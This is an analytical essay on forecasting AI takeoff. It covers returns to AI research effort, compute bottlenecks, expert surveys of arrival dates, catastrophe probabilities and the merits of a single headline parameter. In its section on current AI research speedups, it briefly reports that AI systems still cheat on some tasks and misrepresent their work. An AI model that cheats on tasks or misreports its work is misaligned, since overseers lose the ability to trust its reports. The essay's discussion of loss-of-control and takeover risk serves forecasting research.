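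An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from one input, the rate at which software efficiency is improving, for which published estimates differ tenfold. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The overall figure is close to even odds mostly because so little is known about that rate.

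### Whether compute is the bottleneck

All these estimates concern research labour, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If experiments limit progress, a million more AI researchers would mostly wait for results. Tadepalli says his model leaves out this limit, so his 49 per cent may be too high.

Ho and Whitfill show how much fixed compute could matter. They suppose that a 1 per cent increase in compute raises research output by two-thirds of a per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in labour raises it by one-third of a per cent. If AI labour then grows while compute stays fixed, only the labour share counts, so the effective returns fall to a third of r. Their own r of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and even an r of 1.9 would become about 0.6. Acceleration would need an r above 3.

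That calculation still allows labour to replace some compute. How much depends on the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is high, clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments. When it is zero, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, so adding only one produces no extra progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using two models. In their main model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In the alternative, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the elasticity was close to zero. The data were too limited to show which model was right.

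The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn what works in a large model by testing a small one. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson calls this a key crux. Scaling laws are an encouraging example, since researchers already use small training runs to predict the loss of much larger ones. But a new method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and researchers have to do the large run to find out.

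There is historical evidence for both views. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. But compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either halting progress, which is hard to explain if research needs the two in fixed proportions. This evidence is weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models, because those models have grown along with the supply of compute.

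Training time could also limit takeoff speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. If every improved model needed a new run of that length, a company could complete at most four in succession each year, however fast its AI researchers worked. The company might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving one model after pretraining, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far that can go.

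They nevertheless conclude that a software-driven explosion is possible. They quote Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI, and calculate that at those values, with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Having no other bottleneck is a demanding condition, given that Ho and Whitfill's estimates all fall below 1 when they allow for compute. The paper's signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so even the companies with the best data have senior staff who regard the question as open.

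### How much AI speeds up research now

AI already does a large share of the work inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's models wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI and Google also report using AI throughout their research. But the systems still cheat on some tasks and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

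The share of research tasks that AI does is a weak guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI took over 26 per cent of tasks and people moved to the rest, Davidson's formulas imply that research output would rise by a factor of between 1.35 and 2.5, depending on how much AI labour was available. Even the lower figure could be too high, because people spend time supervising AI and correcting its mistakes. The amount of code a company produces is an even weaker guide, since it may grow greatly without the company making discoveries any faster.

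The most direct evidence of a speedup is METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times is close to the range from Davidson's formulas, but METR measured the progress of models, which also depends on compute, rather than research output. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster in 2026, though a backlog of earlier research could explain that.

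Researchers can't yet estimate r from any of this, because AI can double the pace of research even when r is 0.5, in which case the gain fades as improvements become harder to find. They would need to measure how much further progress each increase in research effort brings. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

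### Takeoff speed and r on the five tests

"A three-year takeoff" has no definite meaning until the forecaster specifies where it starts and ends. Climate scientists can convert between versions of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) with physics, but converting Davidson's years into Christiano's doublings requires a forecast of how quickly businesses will adopt AI. The returns r come closer to a common definition because most researchers use the same equation, but they put different quantities into it. Epoch AI points out that its vision estimate uses training efficiency and its reinforcement learning estimate uses the amount of experience a program needs, while the theory calls for the efficiency of running AI.

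Chess, computer vision and language models provide some independent evidence, though a result for a chess program may not apply to AI research. Nearly all the estimates also rely on the same kind of growth equation, so they would share its errors. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. These would provide a different kind of evidence, much as evidence from past climates differs from evidence from climate models, but few outside the leading companies could afford to run them at the scale of the largest models.

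The rough constancy of r is mostly an assumption. Jones wrote his equation for economies whose research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but forecasters apply it to effort that might grow by orders of magnitude. A new way of training could raise r for a while, and running out of easy improvements could lower it. If r fell from 1.1 to 0.9 halfway through a takeoff, progress would start to slow down.

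Takeoff speed has a direct but incomplete *link* to something people care about, how much time they would have to respond. Governments cannot set r, just as they cannot set ECS, but they could restrict compute. In the simple model with no duplicated work, halving the compute that runs AI researchers doubles every waiting time. If experiments are the bottleneck, a limit on compute might prevent sustained acceleration. However, Davidson says that his framework cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, so it cannot give the time remaining before those dangers.

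A duration in years is *useful to different groups* because it needs little explanation. A health ministry could compare it with the time needed to produce a vaccine, and a legislature with the time needed to pass a law. But the middle 80 per cent of Davidson's simulations spans a factor of about 15, while the IPCC's very likely range for ECS spans a factor of 2.5. Christiano's test would show that takeoff was fast only after output had doubled in a year. Researchers could estimate r earlier, but they would need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and Tadepalli notes that each company currently reports different statistics.

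## The median arrival date and the probability of catastrophe

A government that knows the speed of takeoff still does not know when it will start or how it will end. Forecasters usually give a median date for its start and a probability that it will end in catastrophe. Both numbers summarize forecasts, so they depend on what people will do, like expected warming by 2100 but unlike equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS).

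### How forecasters arrive at a median date

One method is to survey experts. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each respondent gave three estimates, for instance the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI reaching some milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

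The combined median year can differ from what most respondents expect. Suppose five researchers put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 90, 80, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. The average is 48 per cent, so the combined median falls soon after 2050, even though three of the five think arrival by then is unlikely.

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution for a question with written rules and revise it as news arrives, and the site combines the entries. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if something happens by a deadline, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30 per cent. Prices for distant deadlines are less reliable because few traders want to tie up money for decades. Small teams of forecasters also publish joint forecasts. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that one such team, Sentinel, moved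 its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Modellers start from a measurement and extrapolate it. In a very simple example, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to world output, around the end of 2031. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the date would move to 2033. The group gives this method some weight but admits that nobody knows what level of revenue would show that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived.

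More elaborate models have the same difficulty. The group used to predict its Automated Coder milestone from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses" because it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would, and there is strong disagreement about how quickly the trend should accelerate. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

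Any forecast of the arrival date includes guesses about money and politics. Suppose someone sees a 70 per cent chance of AGI before 2030 if companies go at full speed, and a 10 per cent chance if governments slow them down. If she thinks a slowdown has a 20 per cent chance, her overall probability is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58 per cent. If an election persuades her that the chance of a slowdown is 40 per cent, the total falls to 46 per cent. Her median has moved from before 2030 to after it, though she has learned nothing new about AI.

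### How much the date depends on the question

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Both forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between them is still instructive, because an occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks.

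Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. The question about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think of more obstacles. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only about feasibility. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed 352 researchers, had already found a similar gap, with full automation of labour forecast to be 122 years away.

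Forecasts for the same milestone differed depending on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. When people named the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, the median was 17 years away. When people instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the median was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they did not know which was more accurate.

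The newest large panel uses a more detailed definition, which is mostly easier to meet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, was 2047.

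Those dates apply only if more than half of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. The unconditional median is therefore the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (50 divided by 80), which would be in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, but a single median year doesn't show either of these.

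### What moved the date in November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast is much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

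The largest reason for the change was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had assigned a probability below 4 per cent to a speedup that large by November.

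They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on software research per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
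| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but much of the evidence comes from one company. Applying the same conversion to the limits of METR's estimate, 1.3 and 3, gives an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 to 2.4. The group also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

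The group's members have disagreed since they began. When they published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, while others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Forecasters can respond to the same evidence in the same way and still disagree as much as before. In November the group gave a probability of 35 to 65 per cent that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. That range includes 50 per cent, so it allows for a median either before 2028 or later.

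The medians of this group and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are two decades apart, partly because the two groups disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since the panel answered about six months before METR's report. Different definitions can't explain it, because an AI that beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also meet the panel's standard for ability, even if it cost too much at first.

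### What counts as catastrophe

In September 2026 Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, said there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In the same month Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported his statement under a headline about extinction. But people could permanently lose control of AI and survive. Christiano was also referring to "the very near term", while Nanda's estimate, as reported, had no deadline.

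Even careful questions can produce inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and another for the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI. Loss of control is only one way this could happen, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. But the median was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for any cause involving AI. The second question described how the disaster would happen, which may have made it easier to imagine and could explain the higher estimate.

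A third group was asked about the next 100 years, and its median was also 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

None of these questions specified a policy either. The AI Futures Project gives illustrative chances of a takeover of 75 per cent at full speed and 40 per cent with regulation. Someone who accepted those figures and thought regulation 50 per cent likely would report an overall chance of 57.5 per cent. If she came to think regulation 80 per cent likely, she would report 47 per cent. A newspaper might then write that she had become less worried about AI, although only her estimate of the chance of regulation had changed.

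### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether debate could bring such estimates closer together. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month exercise in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

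Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The groups barely converged, despite four months of structured debate and a financial incentive to be persuasive. Nothing they could observe in that time would show who was right about the rest of the century. Climate scientists narrowed the range for ECS when they got better evidence on clouds and past climates, but the tournament's participants had no comparable new evidence.

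The institute later checked some of the tournament's short-term questions about AI. Superforecasters had given the advances that then occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. This suggests that superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress and that experts did so somewhat less. On its own, though, the comparison favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. A fair score would also count predicted advances that did not happen.

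It is also unclear how relevant the result is to extinction risk. Someone can underestimate progress on a benchmark and still be right that people would keep control of more capable systems.

### The case for publishing these numbers

Forecasters who publish numbers can learn how wrong they were. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 10 per cent gets a penalty of 0.81 and a forecast of 60 per cent gets 0.16. A prediction that AI "might advance rapidly" can't be scored this way because it doesn't give a probability.

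Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. Few people besides the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and those leaders only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

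Todd's examples are less independent than they look, because the same period of rapid progress affected them all. They still show a consistent error, which Todd was able to correct in his own forecasts. He had assumed that progress might return to its slower pace from before 2024, and his forecasts improved once he dropped that assumption.

A detailed forecast can also be useful when it is wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures with what had happened and found progress running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland adds that details let people point to the steps they think would or wouldn't happen, and help those who agree decide what to work on.

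The argument from scoring is much stronger for dates than for extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, the expert who said 3 per cent will have a Brier penalty of 0.0009 and the superforecaster who said 0.38 per cent will have one of about 0.00001, both of which are excellent scores. Survival would favour the superforecaster by a factor of only 1.03, because the superforecaster gave it a probability of 99.62 per cent and the expert gave it 97 per cent. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters can test their views on smaller events, such as AI systems escaping human control for a time, but they first have to agree on how those events bear on extinction.

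### When a forecast changes what happens

A forecast of AI's arrival can affect the date, because the people who decide how fast to go may read it. Suppose that without any warning AGI would have an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Suppose also that each 10 points in a published forecast makes governments intervene enough to lower the real chance by 5 points. If the forecast is p per cent, the real chance is

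80 − 0.5p

A forecaster who publishes 80 per cent reduces the real chance to 40 per cent and will probably look alarmist. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is about 53 per cent.

Companies might respond in the opposite way and spend more to avoid losing a race. If the real chance were 40 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast, publishing 40 per cent would raise the real chance to 60 per cent, and only a forecast of 80 per cent would remain correct. Nobody has measured how strongly governments or companies respond to such forecasts, so a forecaster cannot simply calculate the effect and correct for it.

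Lifland and colleagues deal with this by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same article they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development. This is consistent with their assumption, because they are predicting what will happen if nobody takes their advice. Climate scientists do much the same when they project warming under high emissions.

The condition makes the forecast harder to score. If governments impose a long pause, nobody will find out whether a Superhuman AI Researcher would have arrived in 2027. People could also disagree about whether the condition held. OpenAI paused its own training in 2026, and it is unclear whether a somewhat longer pause at one company would count as "substantial".

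The assumption of no slowdown is also becoming less safe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only about 35 per cent of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys asked different questions, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

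Forecasts that can change the outcome they predict are also harder to trust. People who want a pause and companies raising money both have a reason to publish early dates. Until such a date has passed, readers can't easily tell whether the forecaster believed it or published it for tactical reasons.

### The date and the probability on the five tests

Neither number has a common definition. For arrival dates, forecasters could fix this by writing precise rules, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AGI, though even its rules rely on a panel vote. A usable question about catastrophe would have to specify the event, the deadline and the policy, so people would give several probabilities instead of one.

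Surveys, markets and models are less independent as evidence for the median arrival date than they look, because the people behind them read the same reports and follow the same benchmarks. A single METR assessment of one company was enough to move a whole group's forecasts. The probability of catastrophe is harder to estimate because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

The median date is far from *constant*. Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A good forecaster should change a date when the evidence changes, but a date that keeps changing is a poor basis for a treaty or a research programme that has to last ten years. The median probabilities of extinction in Grace and colleagues' surveys were 5 and 10 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, even though the median date for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer. The probabilities may have stayed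 the same only because people choose round numbers and rarely recalculate them.

The probability of catastrophe concerns what people care about most, but it isn't linked to anything they control unless the forecaster gives separate values for different policies. The median arrival date has the same limitation. A minister who learns that the median is 2028 knows roughly when to be ready, but not how many months a cap on compute would delay arrival.

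Both numbers do best on *usefulness to different groups*, since anyone can understand a year or a percentage. They are also easy to misread. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for *AI 2027* because it was the single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Many readers took the title as a confident prediction, and in November 2025 the group added a note to correct them.

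## Arguments for and against agreeing on one number

None of the AI candidates does well on all five tests, but equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) was imperfect too, and climate scientists still gained from using it as a shared parameter. Supporters of an AI headline parameter can argue that it would make results comparable, let evidence accumulate, expose disagreement and give rivals a point to coordinate on.

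### Comparable results

Forecasters need numbers of some kind, because people use the same words for very different probabilities. In 2009 the US Climate Change Science Program described a survey of senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The advisers gave the probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "not likely" when discussing whether a chemical causes cancer. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" differed between advisers by a factor of about 10,000. Some would have used "likely" for a probability that others called "not likely".

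A shared number removes this confusion only if everyone calculates it the same way. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic used some internal benchmarks when it scored its models on Epoch AI's index, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. People can also interpret the same scores differently. Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, though the higher estimate depends heavily on a single jump of about eight points in two months.

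Mowshowitz replies that companies' scores need not be comparable at first, because the trend in each company's own models matters most. That trend is enough to detect an acceleration, but a regulator setting a common limit would also have to know whether two companies with the same score had equally capable models.

Lewis makes a more basic objection, that AI capability has no scale with equal units. In his example, a student's chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent. These might be two equal steps on a statistician's scale, but the student has not necessarily gained two equal amounts of mathematical ability. However, a limit can work without equal units, as long as the more dangerous model always gets the higher score.

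### Accumulating evidence

When researchers estimate the same quantity, each can build on what the others found. OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November, and within two days Cotra and Denain had used them to measure the acceleration in pretraining. Combining estimates also reduces error. If four independent estimates each have a standard error of 1, their average has a standard error of 0.5.

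But the errors may not be independent. Suppose half of the variance in each estimate comes from a mistake that all four share. The standard error of the average is then

√(0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.79

and even a thousand such estimates could not bring it below 0.71. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes the April 2024 break in its index as consistent with a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Lewis suspects that both may reflect the same flaw in measurement, because researchers design benchmarks in response to what current models can do.

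Agreeing on one quantity helps researchers look for shared errors, though it doesn't prevent them. Sherwood and colleagues could test how far their estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity depended on shared assumptions because all their evidence was about the same number. AI researchers could run the same kind of test on an agreed number if they had evidence besides benchmarks, such as data on how much work companies hand over to AI.

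Evidence also stops accumulating once models score near the top of a measure. Developers introduced harder tests, such as BrowseComp and GDPval, to show that their models had not reached dangerous levels of capability. But according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), models were already close to saturating METR's tasks by early 2026. Epoch AI's index is less affected because it can link old benchmarks to new ones, while a forecaster who had relied on one fixed test would have had to start again.

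### Visible disagreement

Precise questions show whether people really disagree. In October 2005, as bird flu spread, researchers surveyed public health and technology experts before a meeting on pandemic preparation. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they asked for the probability that the virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years, and defined "efficient" as able to spread through at least two generations of human infections. An expert who answered 5 per cent and one who answered 50 per cent could not blame the difference on vague wording.

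People can also agree on a number for incompatible reasons. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that AI surpasses human experts by 2035 and a 12.5 per cent chance that people would then lose control of it. Another puts these chances at 20 and 50 per cent. Both put the overall risk at 10 per cent, but the second has much more reason to fund research on control before any such AI exists. Readers would see this disagreement only if the forecasters also published their separate estimates.

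In a political dispute, people may start arguing about a published number itself. *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, 2017) examined the famous claim that, among climate papers that take a position, 97 per cent agree that people are causing warming. The 2013 study behind the claim found that about two-thirds of abstracts took no position. An earlier study had counted 75 per cent of its papers as agreeing, partly by assuming that papers on the effects of warming, or on how to limit it, accepted that people were causing it. When the 2013 team applied its own rules to papers from that study, it counted only 28 per cent as agreeing. None of those papers rejected the consensus, but critics could attack the judgements behind the count.

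Pearce and colleagues conclude that the figure drew scrutiny and created new doubt, and that it served mainly to rally people who already wanted action. The figure measures agreement among scientists rather than a property of the climate, so it is closer to a median from a survey of AI experts than to ECS. Critics could attack such a median by asking who took part and how the organisers worded the questions.

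### A point to coordinate on

Rival companies may each be willing to slow down if the others do, but they first need a shared definition of slowing down. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, and Kaplan responded with similar disclosures. Altman linked the proposal to the White House Accords, under which companies had agreed to set safety standards.

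Whether a common measure is enough depends on what each company would gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose each of two companies gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back.

- If racing alone brings 2, each company does better by holding back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. A common measure can supply that confidence by letting each see where the other stands.
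- If racing alone brings 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Better information changes nothing unless racing also carries a penalty of more than 1.

A common measure is still useful when racing alone brings 4, because nobody can fairly impose a penalty without showing that a company crossed an agreed line. But having a measure does not make anyone willing to impose the penalty. Pearce and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Expectations for the treaty were low even though some claimed that scientists agreed about long-term ozone loss. In their account, the outlook changed because of the unexpected discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, along with reversals by large chemical companies and the European Community. Once governments wanted a treaty, they did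 use a common unit, which weighted each chemical by how much ozone it could destroy.

### What one number leaves out

A single number is sufficient only if every decision depends on it alone. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) instead describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes, which covers how likely each failure is and how bad it would be.

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect some dangerous AI ability to arrive in six years, in the sense that six years is their median. Each has a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, is 0.4 for Ana and 1.2 for Ben. The probability of arrival within t years is

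P = Φ(ln(t ÷ 6) ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For two years, ln(2 ÷ 6) is −1.10. Dividing by σ gives −2.75 for Ana and −0.92 for Ben, and Φ turns these into 0.3 and 18 per cent.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Spread (σ) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Median | 6 years | 6 years |
| Chance of arrival within two years | 0.3 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Chance of waiting more than 20 years | 0.1 per cent | 16 per cent |
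| Time until the chance reaches 10 per cent | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Mean | 6.5 years | 12.3 years |

Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a precaution that would prevent $100 million of damage if the ability arrives within two years, and would otherwise be useless. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of such an early arrival is above 10 per cent. It would prevent an average of $18 million of damage on Ben's forecast but only $300,000 on Ana's, so the government should buy it on Ben's forecast and not on Ana's. Because the two forecasts have the same median, the government cannot make this decision from the median alone.

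Reporting the mean instead would be worse. Ben's distribution includes some very long waits, so his mean is almost twice Ana's. He would look less worried than Ana, even though he thinks arrival within two years is 60 times as likely as she does.

The median is enough for some decisions. If a ministry must choose a date to be ready by, and each year too late is as bad as each year too early, the median is the best choice under either forecast. If each year too late is nine times as bad, the best choice is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 10 per cent. The ministry should then be ready in 3.6 years if it trusts Ana and 1.3 years if it trusts Ben. When preparing for a disaster, being late is usually much worse than being early, and Weitzman's argument about extreme warming concerns a more severe version of this imbalance.

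### False precision and herding

Scientists often make the margin of error on an agreed number too small, so the number looks more trustworthy than it is. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published 1986) examined how well physicists had judged their own errors. One example is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by 0.6 per cent, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. The discrepancy came to light only 15 years later.

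Henrion and Fischhoff checked how often later results fell outside a range that should have contained 98 per cent of them. They called this share the *surprise index*, and it should be 2 per cent. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that it was between about 10 and 40 per cent. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias reports 7 per cent for 306 estimates of particle properties, and between 7 and 57 per cent, with a median of 14, for seven smaller sets.

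Official recommended values had the same problem, although the experts who chose them tried to allow for every source of error. CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008) shows that the error margin on the recommended speed of light did not include today's value for about 25 years in the early twentieth century. The margin was one standard deviation, which should miss about a third of the time, so a single miss would not be surprising, but a miss lasting 25 years suggests that successive recommendations shared an error.

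Researchers may share errors because they use similar methods, or because they look harder for mistakes when a result differs from what they expect. Henrion and Fischhoff mention that six measurements of an asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well before 1973. Later, more accurate measurements consistently differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found the cause.

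Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that physics results were more likely to agree if they were published around the same time. He calls this a bandwagon effect, though common methods could also produce it. When laboratories measured the same thing without knowing one another's results, 12 per cent of pairs disagreed by more than five standard deviations, compared with 2.4 per cent in particle physics and almost none if the stated errors had been right. The bandwagon effect therefore cannot be the main reason that stated errors are too small, since they were also too small when laboratories could not see one another's results. But it may hide the problem, because results that agree appear to confirm each other.

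Measurements of important quantities were no more reliable either. For seven fundamental constants, including the speed of light, about 8 per cent of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than five standard deviations. Choosing a headline parameter for AI would attract more research to it, but Bailey's results give no reason to expect the stated errors to become more accurate.

Forecasts are usually less reliable than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that new physical measurements differ from old ones by more than two stated standard deviations about a quarter of the time, while projections of population and energy use are off by that much almost half the time. If errors followed a bell curve and the stated uncertainties were accurate, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters do much better because they make many similar predictions and soon learn the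 results. Forecasters of AI benchmarks get some feedback of this kind, but nobody gets it for estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

An agreed value might also bias new forecasts towards it. CCSP describes an experiment in which people saw a number they believed came from a spinning wheel, then estimated the percentage of United Nations countries that were African. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect. If a seemingly random number can do this, a respected expert consensus probably can too, as the study of the 1.5 to 4.5 °C range for ECS suggested. Forecasters could reduce the effect by recording their own estimates before seeing the agreed one, much as laboratories do in Bailey's blind comparisons.

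### A measure used as a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people try to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* now refers to the general problem that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics in the same decade. For example, if a city judges its detectives by the share of crimes they solve, the detectives can raise that share by offering leniency to burglars who confess to additional crimes, including some the burglars did not commit.

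A target can also do harm without any dishonesty. Suppose a company has ten units of effort to spend on safety, and its score on a safety index is

score = real safety work + 2 × work that only improves the score

For example, a company might put all ten of its units of effort into real safety work and score 10 on the index. If a regulator then requires a score of 12, the company can comply by moving two units to work that only improves the score but earns two points per unit, which gives 8 + 4 = 12. The index rises by 20 per cent while real safety work falls by 20 per cent, without the company breaking any rule.

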